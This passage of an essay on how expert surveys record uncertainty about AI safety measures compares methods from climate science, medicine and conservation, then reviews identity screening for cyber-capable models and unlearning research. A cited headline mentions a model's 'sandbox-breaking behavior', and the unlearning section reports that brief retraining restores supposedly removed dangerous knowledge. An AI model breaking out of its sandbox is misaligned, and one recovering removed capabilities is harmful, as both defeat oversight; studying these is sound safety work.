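In a second survey, the researchers added a "don't know" option to the card for a random half of the sample. On the question about the European Commission, the share of "don't know" answers rose from 24.0% to 31.2%, but the share choosing the midpoint barely changed, from 24.7% to 23.9%. The extra "don't know" answers came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On the question about genetically modified food, adding the option made no clear difference to either share.

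The follow-up question worked much better than the "don't know" option. Among people who weren't offered the option, it reduced the share of midpoint answers about the European Commission from 24.7% to 5.0%. Some people may have accepted "no opinion" as an easy way to end the discussion, so the true share of neutral opinions could be higher. The topics were also deliberately obscure. Still, almost a third of experts chose the midpoint on some statements in the AI threshold survey, and a follow-up question would take up only those experts' time.

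### Pressing people for an answer

Surveyors can also ask people who said "don't know" for their best guess. The value of these guesses seems to depend on the subject. According to Krosnick's review, election forecasts in Ohio were more accurate when pollsters counted the candidates that undecided voters leaned towards. He also cites interviews on political facts, such as which party had more seats in the House of Representatives. When interviewers pressed harder for answers, the numbers of right and wrong answers rose about equally, as they would if people were guessing.

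But people sometimes know more than they think. In a 1929 experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, people took the same true-or-false test twice, first leaving blank anything they didn't know, then guessing instead. Scores were higher when they guessed, even though the researchers subtracted wrong answers from right ones so that pure guessing would gain nothing on average. An expert who claims to know nothing about a measure may also have a hunch that is better than chance.

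Before pressing people for an answer, it would help to find out why they don't have one. The American election study of 1956 recorded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". On average, about 60% of the people who didn't take a side had no opinion and 34% said it depended. In 1960, the figures were 53% and 41%. People who say it depends have already considered the question, so pressing them is more likely to reveal a real leaning. With experts, asking what the answer depends on may be more useful than pressing them.

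### From the public to experts

The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public. The closest match to experts is the best-informed group in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, and removing "don't know" hardly changed the balance of their opinions. The same may be true of specialists who rate measures in their own field. But a mixed panel also includes people who know a great deal about one kind of measure and nothing about another. An election scholar rating unlearning may be more like the people who knew little about the estate tax.

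Converse thought that political elites had real opinions where the public often had none. He cited a 1958 study of candidates for Congress, whose views were more consistent across issues than the public's. Smith considers this weak evidence, because Converse had no repeated interviews with the candidates to show whether their answers were stable. People can also hold consistent views on issues they know little about. For example, an expert who distrusts AI companies may rate every form of outside oversight highly, including forms she has never studied.

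Experts may also feel pressure to give an opinion because they have a reputation to protect. On the European Commission question, 46% of the people who chose the midpoint when they meant "don't know" said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who said "don't know" openly. *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policies that didn't exist. Such answers were most common among people who said they were interested in politics, whereas American researchers had found them mostly among the less educated. However, scientists are used to writing that something is unknown, and a web questionnaire has no interviewer to impress.

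Experts' motivation is just as hard to predict. They care more about AI safety measures than most people care about nanotechnology, but they are busy and the surveys are long.

None of these experiments offered "not feasible", so they can't tell us what experts would have answered without it.

### An experiment for AI surveys

Researchers could find out by randomly giving experts one of three versions of the same questionnaire.

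| Version | What experts see for each measure | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined | One statement: the measure would reduce the risk | Five ratings or "not feasible" |
| Separate | A question on whether anyone could implement the measure robustly with present knowledge, then a statement that it would reduce the risk if it worked | Yes or no, then five ratings |
| Plain | The same statement as in the combined version | Five ratings |

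In a second randomization, the researchers would add an "I don't know" option to every question for half the experts in each group. This would create six groups, but the researchers could still use the whole panel to study the effect of the option. They should balance the groups by field, so that one version doesn't end up with most of the machine-learning researchers, and show the measures in a random order.

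Comparing the combined and separate versions would show whether "not feasible" votes understate doubts about the science. Suppose 9% of experts tick "not feasible" for a measure in the combined version, but 25% answer no to a separate question. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 83 experts per version, or 250 in total. A panel of 76, as in the 2024 survey, would provide only about 25 per version.

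Changes in average ratings would be even harder to detect. If the 9% all switched to "strongly disagree" in the plain version and everyone else averaged 4 out of 5, the average would fall to 3.73. With a typical standard deviation of 1, the researchers would need about 215 experts per version to detect that reliably for a single measure. They could look for a consistent difference across many measures, but ratings by the same expert aren't independent.

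A smaller panel could answer twice, with the versions swapped after a few weeks, much as Elkjær and Wlezien did. Suppose 50 experts answered both the combined and the separate version, and eight of them called a measure infeasible only in the separate one while nobody did the reverse. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have a probability below 1%. Experts who have seen the feasibility question may keep it in mind when they answer the other version, so the first round would have to provide the main comparison, and the researchers should check whether the order made a difference.

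At the end of the second round, experts who had ticked "not feasible" or "I don't know" would give a rating anyway and say how confident they were in it. Those who had chosen the midpoint would say whether they had a neutral opinion or no opinion. These questions have to come last, because experts who expect them may change their earlier answers to avoid the extra work.

The questionnaire could also include one invented measure with a plausible name. The share of experts who rated it would indicate how many were rating measures they had never heard of, and whether "I don't know" reduced that number. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the measure was invented, which would annoy some of them and might make them less willing to take part in the next survey. Losing participants would be a problem because so few people are qualified to answer.

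A split-ballot experiment shows whether answers depend on the version of the question, but judging which version is better requires outside evidence. Gilljam and Granberg could compare people's answers with their votes. For AI safety measures, researchers could ask all the experts to predict the results of future tests, such as whether a model will regain an unlearned capability after a fixed amount of retraining. If experts who answered "not feasible" predicted the results better than those who strongly disagreed that the measure works, that would be a good reason to keep the two answers separate. If answers to a separate feasibility question matched the results even better, survey designers should use that question instead, even though it makes the questionnaire longer.

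## How climate science, medicine and conservation record missing evidence

Other fields have long had to judge measures that hardly anyone has tested. Many of their systems separately rate the size of an effect, the strength of the evidence for it, and how ready the method is for use. For example, a treatment can look very powerful in one small trial, and a fully developed device can do little good. On an agreement scale with a "not feasible" option, experts have to combine all three judgements in one answer.

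### Six kinds of feasibility

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, rates the feasibility of ways to limit warming on 18 indicators. These belong to six dimensions: geophysical, environmental, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. The technological dimension, for instance, covers how simple an option is to operate, how quickly it can expand and how mature it is. For each indicator, the IPCC's authors choose one of these codes:

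| Code | Meaning | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| + | The indicator makes the option more feasible | Two plus points |
| ± | The evidence is mixed | One plus, one minus |
| – | The indicator makes the option less feasible | Two minus points |
| 0 or NA | The indicator has no effect or does not apply | None |
| LE | Limited evidence | None |
| NE | No evidence | None |

The authors add up the points in each dimension and compare them with the maximum possible. For capturing carbon dioxide and using or storing it, the supplement to the IPCC's *Chapter 6* gives a minus for simplicity, a ± for scalability and a minus for maturity. That makes five minus points and one plus point out of a possible six, so the technology counts mostly as a barrier.

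The ± code records mixed evidence more clearly than the midpoint does in AI surveys. It means that studies exist but have conflicting results, while LE and NE mean that there is little or no evidence. In its chart of methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air, the IPCC marks limited or missing evidence with a slash, marks indicators that don't apply with an X, and uses darker shading for higher confidence.

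One of those methods is enhanced weathering, in which farmers would spread crushed silicate rock on their fields to react with carbon dioxide and store it. The worksheets in the IPCC's *Chapter 12 Supplementary Material Cross-sectoral Perspectives* mark eight of the method's 18 indicators as having limited or no evidence.

| Dimension | Limited or no evidence | What the authors noted |
| --- | --- | --- |
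| Geophysical | 1 of 3 indicators | Farmers could use existing cropland |
| Environmental | 4 of 4 | Wind may carry rock dust |
| Technological | 0 of 3 | The equipment exists, but long-term field demonstrations are missing |
| Economic | 1 of 2 | Removing a tonne costs $160 to $190 in developed countries and $55 to $120 in developing ones |
| Socio-cultural | 1 of 3 | The US and UK public support limited trials but worry about new mines |
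| Institutional | 1 of 3 | Existing rules for fertiliser may be enough for natural rock |

The IPCC's summary rates enhanced weathering positively on the geophysical and technological dimensions and negatively on cost, and reports limited evidence on the other three. If a survey had asked only whether the method was feasible, one expert might have said yes because farmers already own spreaders, and another might have said no because nobody has shown that it works over many years in the field. Both answers would have been right about the dimension each expert was considering.

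The IPCC also lists readiness, potential and cost in separate columns. It gives readiness on a nine-step scale developed by engineers, where 9 is the most mature.

| Method | Readiness | Potential, billion tonnes of CO₂ a year | Cost per tonne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ocean alkalinity enhancement (adding minerals so that seawater absorbs more CO₂) | 1–2 | 1–100 | $40–260 |
| Enhanced weathering | 3–4 | 2–4 (all published estimates: under 1 to 95) | $50–200 |
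| Planting forests | 8–9 | 0.5–10 | $0–240 |
| Improved forest management | 8–9 | 0.1–2.1 | Insufficient data |

The method with the highest possible potential is the least ready, and the IPCC cannot estimate the cost of one of the most mature methods. An AI survey could produce a similar table for unlearning, audits and other safety measures if it asked about each column separately.

The IPCC's main chart of mitigation options for policymakers left out those without an estimated potential, so that nobody would think their potential was zero. But a policymaker who looks only at the chart won't know that these options exist. Giving each of them a labelled row with no bar would have avoided both problems.

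### Agreement without much evidence

Climate researchers used a related method to assess ways of adapting to warming. In *Assessing the feasibility of adaptation options*, Singh, Ford and colleagues (2020) describe rating 23 options for an IPCC report, drawing on 603 references. At least three authors checked each rating. The team marked an indicator as having limited evidence if it had two papers or fewer.

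They also rated evidence and agreement separately for each option. Three options had robust evidence, 16 had medium evidence and four had limited evidence. Two of those four, more efficient livestock systems and protecting heavy industry from climate damage, still had high agreement. An AI survey that reports only the share of experts who agree can't show where agreement is high but evidence is limited. If 90% of a panel endorses a measure, the experts may have seen it work, or they may find the same untested argument convincing.

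Singh and colleagues scored each dimension by averaging its indicators, leaving out those with limited or no evidence. This keeps missing evidence from lowering the score, but the average may then depend on very few indicators. If an option scored 3 on one of four indicators and nobody had studied the others, its average would be 3, which is in the range for insignificant barriers (2.5 to 3). The researchers guarded against this by marking a dimension grey when there was too little literature to assess it. An AI survey that drops "I don't know" answers needs a similar rule for when too few ratings remain.

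The researchers also warn that older options may seem to face more barriers than new ones because people have had more time to find them. This could easily happen with AI safety measures. Companies have used harmlessness training on products with millions of users, who have found many ways around it. Far fewer people have tried to break a technique that exists only in a few papers. So a short list of known problems is weak evidence that a technique is feasible, unless someone has looked for problems.

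Assessments can also rate feasibility because effectiveness is harder to judge. According to a brief from the Overshoot Commission, an international group that studied what to do if warming exceeds agreed limits, the IPCC made feasibility its main criterion for adaptation because evidence on effectiveness was limited. This is sensible, but a highly feasible option may still achieve little. One assessment in the IPCC's *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability* therefore has five indicators of effectiveness as well as 11 of feasibility. Each score is an average of at least five papers, and cells with fewer papers are blank.

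The biggest difference from the AI surveys is that the climate authors had to find and cite studies before they gave a rating, so readers can check those studies and dispute the rating. Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rely on what they already knew, and a respondent who ticked "not feasible" for unlearning may have read many papers on it or none. A survey could reduce such differences in background knowledge by giving everyone a two-page summary of the studies on each measure. The summaries for 27 measures would total 54 pages, so each expert should probably get only a few of the measures.

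Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, found that the IPCC often based its statements of confidence on expert judgement rather than a process that others could repeat. They recommend basing the statements on systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question according to fixed rules.

### When not to ask

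Sometimes an expert panel can't help, however well researchers design the questionnaire. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has interviewed climate experts since the 1990s, says the main condition for elicitation to make sense is that someone has predictive expertise. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the slides for a talk based partly on that paper, he writes that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict anything about it. He becomes more doubtful about elicitation the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, rather than on facts that science can establish with data and well-tested models.

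By that standard, some questions about AI safety measures suit a panel much better than others. A machine-learning researcher may be able to predict whether retraining will restore an unlearned capability. It isn't obvious that anyone can predict whether mandatory audits would reduce harm to democracy, because that depends on companies, voters and governments. If a survey put both questions in the same grid, the percentages would look equally reliable.

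Morgan also insists that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research. He considers it useful when a decision can't wait for the studies. The European AI Office was in roughly that situation in 2024. But a regulator with two years and a few capable laboratories should probably pay for an experiment on unlearning instead of another survey.

He also objects to vague words. Members of a scientific advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency once gave numerical meanings to terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among them by a factor of about 10,000. AI surveys that ask whether a measure would "effectively reduce" a risk have the same problem.

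Morgan prefers long interviews in which experts give ranges and have to defend them. In his example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip on which he missed his flight and raises the maximum to 65. A questionnaire would have recorded 45. In most of his studies, Morgan also brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can mention studies that conflict with an answer. Experts sometimes change their answer, but more often they already know the study and explain why they distrust it. For AI safety measures, those explanations might be more useful than the ratings.

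Another of his techniques separates the size of a factor's influence from the uncertainty about it. Experts sort cards, each naming a factor, by how strongly the factor affects the outcome, then sort them again by how much the factor adds to their uncertainty. An expert on audits might rank the auditor's access to the model first for influence and the quality of the tests first for uncertainty, because she knows what effect access has but has no idea how much the tests miss.

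Experts can also answer with a range of probabilities. In a study published in 2009, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists about five possible major changes in the climate system, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and let them give an interval instead of a single number. Someone who had no idea could answer "0% to 100%", which is distinguishable from a considered estimate of 50%. If nine experts give a probability of 5% and a tenth gives the full interval, the average is between 4.5% and 14.5%, so readers can see how much one expert's ignorance affects the result.

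Neither technique is practical with hundreds of experts and 27 measures. Morgan, however, aims to cover the main schools of thought rather than a representative sample. He generally prefers to show the range of answers rather than combine them, because an average of two incompatible theories may be a view that nobody holds. After a large survey, researchers could conduct a dozen interviews on one disputed measure to find out what the "not feasible" votes meant.

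### Insufficient evidence as a verdict

Doctors need advice on whether to offer a screening test even if nobody knows whether it helps. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of volunteer experts, reads a systematic review of the studies on each service, then grades the service based on its judgement of the net benefit (benefits minus harms) and the certainty of that judgement.

| Certainty | Substantial net benefit | Moderate | Small | Zero or negative |
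| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

The "I" stands for insufficient evidence. The studies are missing, poor or contradictory, so the Task Force can't weigh the service's benefits against its harms. A "D" means the Task Force is reasonably sure the service has no net benefit and recommends against it. An expert who reached either verdict might tick "somewhat disagree" on an agreement scale.

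Lung cancer screening shows why the difference matters. The Task Force gave it an "I" in 2004. In 2011, a trial with more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers found that screening with low-dose CT scans led to 20% fewer lung cancer deaths than screening with chest X-rays. The Task Force changed the grade to a "B" for people at high risk in 2013. If it had used one grade for both unproven and useless services, the 2004 grade could have made the trial look like a waste of money.

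Doctors still have to decide what to do when a patient asks for a service graded "I", so the Task Force tells them how much illness the service might prevent, what harm it could do, what it costs and how commonly doctors already offer it. A report on an AI survey could give the same four kinds of information for each measure with many non-substantive answers. For unlearning, a regulator would want to know how dangerous the targeted capability is, whether removing it damages the model in other ways, what the process costs and which companies already use it.

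AI researchers would find it harder to copy the evidence behind the grades. Lung cancer is common enough for a trial to count deaths, but nobody can run a trial that counts engineered pandemics. Attackers also adapt to new safeguards, while tumours don't adapt to better scanners. If an AI panel accepted only evidence on final outcomes, it would have to give an "I" to nearly every measure against catastrophic risks, which wouldn't help a regulator choose between them.

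### Rating the evidence for an effect

In GRADE, a system that many medical organisations use, reviewers estimate the effect and rate their certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials normally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are badly designed, contradict each other, are too small, examine a different situation from the one in question, or probably leave out results that researchers chose not to publish. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

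Suppose researchers randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without a new filter and find 40% fewer harmful answers with the filter. The certainty of the evidence starts at high. It falls to moderate because they tested an older model than the one a regulator cares about, and then to low because the trial was small. The estimate is still 40%. An agreement scale would combine the estimate and its certainty into a single answer, such as "somewhat agree".

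Panels that use GRADE to write guidelines also judge feasibility separately. On the standard form, they record whether the intervention is feasible to implement as "no", "probably no", "probably yes", "yes", "varies" or "don't know". "Varies" would have suited the participants in the AI threshold survey who thought that the best number of thresholds depended on the context. The row on certainty also has an answer for when the reviewers found no studies, so panels don't have to record missing evidence as weak evidence.

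GRADE works less well when the thing being tested changes quickly. A blood-pressure drug is still the same molecule ten years after its trial, but test results for a filter may no longer apply once the company replaces the model behind it. The certainty rating would then have to fall with each new release until someone repeated the test.

### "Unable to score"

Medical researchers also run Delphi studies that resemble AI surveys more closely. If every trial for a disease measures something different, doctors can't compare the results, so researchers ask patients and clinicians which outcomes all trials should measure. Participants usually rate the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9, and many of these studies also let them answer "unable to score". Studies commonly define consensus as at least 70% giving a score of 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% giving 1 to 3.

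A fixed threshold makes the choice of denominator decisive. Suppose that 100 people respond, with these results for one outcome:

| Answer | People | Share of all 100 | Share of the 90 who gave a score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 9 | 66 | 66% | 73.3% |
| 4 to 6 | 14 | 14% | 15.6% |
| 1 to 3 | 10 | 10% | 11.1% |
| Unable to score | 10 | 10% | – |

The outcome misses the threshold if the researchers count everyone, but reaches it if they leave out the ten who couldn't score it. In a more extreme case, 80 of 100 participants can't score an outcome and 15 of the other 20 rate it highly, which counts as 75% agreement even though only 15% of all participants endorsed it. Researchers can prevent such results by choosing the denominator and a minimum number of scores before they see any answers. Researchers who define consensus in an AI survey should do the same.

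"Unable to score" has a narrower meaning than "not feasible". It mostly records that the respondent lacks knowledge that others in the field have. A patient may not know what a laboratory marker is, for example, but a specialist can explain it. Respondents rate how much an outcome matters, not whether a treatment works, so their answers rarely depend on a fact that the whole field has yet to discover. An AI survey could use the option to record gaps in a respondent's own knowledge, but would need another way to record what the whole field doesn't know.

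### Conservation's "unknown effectiveness"

Conservation Evidence, a project at the University of Cambridge, collects studies of actions to protect wildlife, such as putting up nest boxes or building tunnels under roads for toads. Its staff search journals and summarise each study in plain language. A panel of researchers and practitioners reads the summaries and scores each action from 0 to 100 on effectiveness, certainty of the evidence, and harm to the target species. The panel uses the Delphi method, and the medians of the final scores determine each action's category.

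| Category | Effectiveness | Certainty | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficial | Over 60 | Over 60 | Under 20 |
| Likely to be beneficial | Over 60 | 40 to 60 | Under 20 |
| Likely to be beneficial (alternative route) | 40 to 60 | 40 or more | Under 20 |
| Trade-off between benefits and harms | 40 or more | 40 or more | 20 or more |
| Unlikely to be beneficial | Under 40 | 40 to 60 | Under 20 |
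| Likely to be ineffective or harmful | Under 40 | Over 60 | Any |
| Likely to be ineffective or harmful (alternative route) | Under 40 | 40 or more | 20 or more |
| Unknown effectiveness | Any | Under 40 | Any |

An action counts as "unknown effectiveness" if the panel's median certainty score is below 40, however promising the results look, so no panellist has to choose that category. If the project has found no studies of an action, it lists the action as having no evidence and the panel doesn't score it.

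This may be the easiest of these systems for an AI survey to copy. An expert would give unlearning 70 for effectiveness and 30 for certainty instead of ticking "not feasible", and the researchers would classify it as unknown. They would keep her effectiveness score, which the 2024 survey would have lost. They would also apply the same certainty cutoff to everyone, so her answer wouldn't depend on how sure she likes to be before giving a rating.

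The cutoffs are arbitrary, and small changes in scores near them can move an action into another category. An action with an effectiveness of 70 and no harm goes from "unknown" to "likely to be beneficial" if its median certainty rises from 39 to 41, so a regulator should look at the scores as well as the label.

The panel is supposed to judge the evidence in the summaries, not its own experience, which keeps folklore out of assessments of measures such as toad tunnels. In AI safety, much of the relevant knowledge is inside companies that don't publish it, so a panel that read only public studies could rate a measure's effectiveness as unknown when several engineers know how well it works. But if a survey relies on those engineers' unpublished experience, readers can't check it. Researchers could ask for one judgment based on published evidence and another based on experience, and report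 them separately.

### A ladder for readiness

A regulator can't tell from any of these evidence scores how much work is left before people can use a method. NASA engineers developed technology readiness levels to measure that, and the IPCC's readiness column uses the same scale.

| Level | What engineers have achieved |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Worked out a possible application |
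| 3 | Shown in experiments that the concept can work |
| 4 | Tested components in the laboratory |
| 5 | Tested components in realistic conditions |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype where people will use it |
| 8 | Completed and qualified the actual system |
| 9 | Used the system successfully in real operations |

Each level describes a test that somebody has or hasn't done, so it leaves experts less room for interpretation than "not feasible" does. If one expert rates unlearning at 3 and another rates it at 6, they can compare the experiments they have in mind. A regulator could also decide in advance to fund research on measures at levels 1 to 5, pay for trials at 6 and 7, and consider requiring measures at 8 and 9.

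But the levels don't measure whether a method is worth using. Planting forests has reached level 8 or 9, but the amount of carbon it could remove is still uncertain by a factor of 20. Know-your-customer checks could similarly be at level 9 because banks use them every day, even if they stop very few people from misusing AI.

A single scale of readiness levels can also hide problems between components that work well separately. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which flew in 1996, reused navigation software that had a perfect record on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained sideways speed faster, which made a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. In 2006, the systems engineer Brian Sauser and colleagues proposed a separate scale for how well components work together, which they combined with the readiness levels to rate the whole system.

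How well an AI safety measure works depends heavily on the rest of the system. An unlearning method may work until the company connects the model to a search engine that can find the deleted information. A filter that works on English text may fail when another component translates the request. Experts would therefore need to rate a measure for a named kind of system and say whether anyone has tested it together with the company's other safeguards.

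Realistic conditions are also harder to define for AI than for a rocket. Engineers know roughly how much heat and vibration to expect during a launch, and can reproduce both on the ground. For a safeguard against misuse, realistic conditions include skilled people who keep looking for a way around it. A measure could pass every test at level 7 and drop back to level 4 when someone publishes a new attack, so a rating should include a date and list the attacks the measure has withstood.

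## What became of the measures most often called not feasible

KYC screening, unlearning and safety cases drew the most "not feasible" votes in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues. Since then, AI companies have started checking the identities of customers who want their most dangerous models, researchers have tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it, and Anthropic has published a written argument that one of its models poses little risk. These developments provide some evidence of how well the few experts who cast those votes had judged the science.

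### What would count for or against a vote

Launching a measure proves that a company can put it in place, but not that the measure is robust, which is what "not feasible" was about. A launched measure can still fail to stop the people it is meant to stop. It is best to decide what each kind of evidence would mean before looking at any of it.

| Evidence | What it means for a "not feasible" vote |
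| --- | --- |
| Companies use the measure, but nobody has published a serious test of it | Wrong if the expert meant that nobody could put it in place; robustness is still open |
| The measure withstood skilled people who tried to defeat it | Strong evidence against the vote |
| The measure failed such a test | Strong evidence for the vote |
| The measure works, but much of the risk is out of its reach | The measure is less useful than it looks, but the science may be mature |

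The experts voted in August 2024, based on what was known then. If someone invented a working method for a measure in 2025, a "not feasible" vote on that measure is out of date, but it may have been right at the time.

We also know little about why they voted as they did. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility. Uuk and colleagues' summary of those comments covers unlearning in some detail but doesn't mention KYC screening or safety cases. For those two, the best clues are the experts' more general remarks about whether the measures would work.

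### KYC screening: who gets the strongest models

Companies have gone furthest with KYC screening in cybersecurity. Anthropic's generally available models refuse most cyber work because, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted.

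In November 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for cybersecurity and biomedical research, and organisations have to apply for it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable blocks requests for code that exploits a flaw and for most biology research, and an older Claude model answers them instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

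The application rule is less strict than it sounds. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers that all include Mythos 5.2, and individuals can apply for the lowest one. Pogorelec reports that customers on the Enterprise plan don't need to join the programme if they use Mythos through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Maximum users |
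| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

Individuals must show a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and organisations confirm that they protect their accounts, for instance by replacing access keys at least every seven days.

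Applicants for the middle tier must show a track record. A firm that tests other companies' security can cite public credit for a flaw it discovered. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, run background checks, and supply a recent client reference or similar document. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

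People on the free plan or without an accepted ID can't join the programme. Individuals can't get either of the upper tiers, regardless of skill. Companies can't yet use the programme to build products in which their own customers give the model instructions, because Anthropic would have vetted the company but not the people using the model. In 2024, some experts worried that know-your-customer (KYC) screening would shut out legitimate researchers and violate privacy. The first worry at least has some basis, because a talented newcomer may have neither a certificate nor a public record.

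OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier with models trained specially for cybersecurity. Red requires a separate approval and stronger verification, and GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November 2026, requires yet another approval. Only a small number of approved customers could use that model at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could improve security for others. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also forbids customers to resell or pass on their access.

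### What an identity check can miss

These programmes show that companies can put KYC screening in place. To test whether it is robust, someone would have to try to get in under false pretences, or at least count the screening errors. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of whom are criminals. A check that catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly rejects 3% of everyone else would let in two criminals and turn away about 300 honest applicants. Anthropic gives target waiting times of two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, but no error rates, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

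An identity check also can't show what someone intends to do. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Real scientists would probably pass an identity check and may be truthful about their jobs, but their research could still be dangerous, whether or not they mean harm.

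Anthropic therefore also bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage, and normally requires members to let it store their data so it can look for misuse. For now, most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of the automated warnings. The monitoring may matter more than the passport check, since it can also catch an approved user who turns malicious or loses control of an account.

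KYC screening has no effect on models that anyone can download, because people can run them without a company's permission. Several experts made this point in 2024 and also doubted that screening would stop governments, which can create convincing fake companies and identities. This gap in screening may grow quickly. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic expects cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities to arrive soon, and some of them may come from developers who don't screen their customers.

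Screening can still give defenders time. If attackers need six months to get an equally capable model elsewhere, approved defenders have six months to find and fix the flaws first. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, described working through Firefox's code with successive Claude models and said each round left fewer and subtler bugs. That is a real benefit, but it comes from giving defenders access and doesn't show how well screening keeps attackers out.

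Governments may also want companies to screen users for things the companies aren't ready to check. In June 2026, a directive from President Donald Trump barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Anthropic may have had several reasons for shutting down access, but checking the nationality of everyone who uses a mass-market product is a much bigger job than vetting security professionals who apply.

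I would not count the seven or so "not feasible" votes for KYC screening as correct. Companies can check identities, and doing so didn't take a scientific breakthrough. The experts were right if they meant that screening can't control access to every dangerous model, but that is a limit on its reach, and the survey asked about immaturity. We still don't know whether the checks keep out a determined impostor.

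### Unlearning: whether the knowledge comes back

To make a finished model forget something, engineers usually train it a little further on two sets of text. One contains the knowledge they want to remove, and the other contains ordinary material that the model should still handle well. Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, one of the two papers behind the survey's description of unlearning, minimise the sum of two errors:

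total error = forget error + α × retain error

The forget error measures how far the model's internal activity on dangerous text is from a fixed random pattern. As training reduces this error, dangerous text produces something like noise inside the model. The retain error measures how far the activity on ordinary text has drifted from that of the original model, and α sets how much weight the engineers give to limiting that drift.

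The method worked well when judged by an ordinary exam. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) fell from 63.7% to 31.2%; guessing would give 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

A model can fail an exam after unlearning either because the knowledge is gone or because the model can no longer access it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They retrained models on some of the facts that were supposed to have been removed, then asked about other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. If the knowledge were gone, the retraining shouldn't have helped with those questions, but the models regained 88% of their original accuracy.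 A model that had answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning would be back at about 70%.

Results for these methods were no better in 2025. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. A step is one small update to the model's parameters, and the original training takes many thousands.

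Unlearning that only hides knowledge may still be enough to stop many customers from getting at it if a company keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't let them retrain it. Unlearning is weakest for downloadable models, which users can retrain and which KYC screening can't cover either.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also avoid the problem by removing the dangerous material from the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered the training data and then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a small model to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

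The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. In the researchers' own comparison, the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Some experts feared in 2024 that filtering would be laborious and make models less capable, but neither happened in these tests. They also worried that a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text. That concern remains, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters is small and a much larger one may be better at this. One expert in the survey predicted that curation would work better on the models of the following two years than on more advanced ones, and experiments on small models can't show whether that was right.

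Anthropic's own filtering experiment, published in August 2025, had a more modest result. The company removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability. The model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Because that advantage was small even before filtering, the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a strong model.

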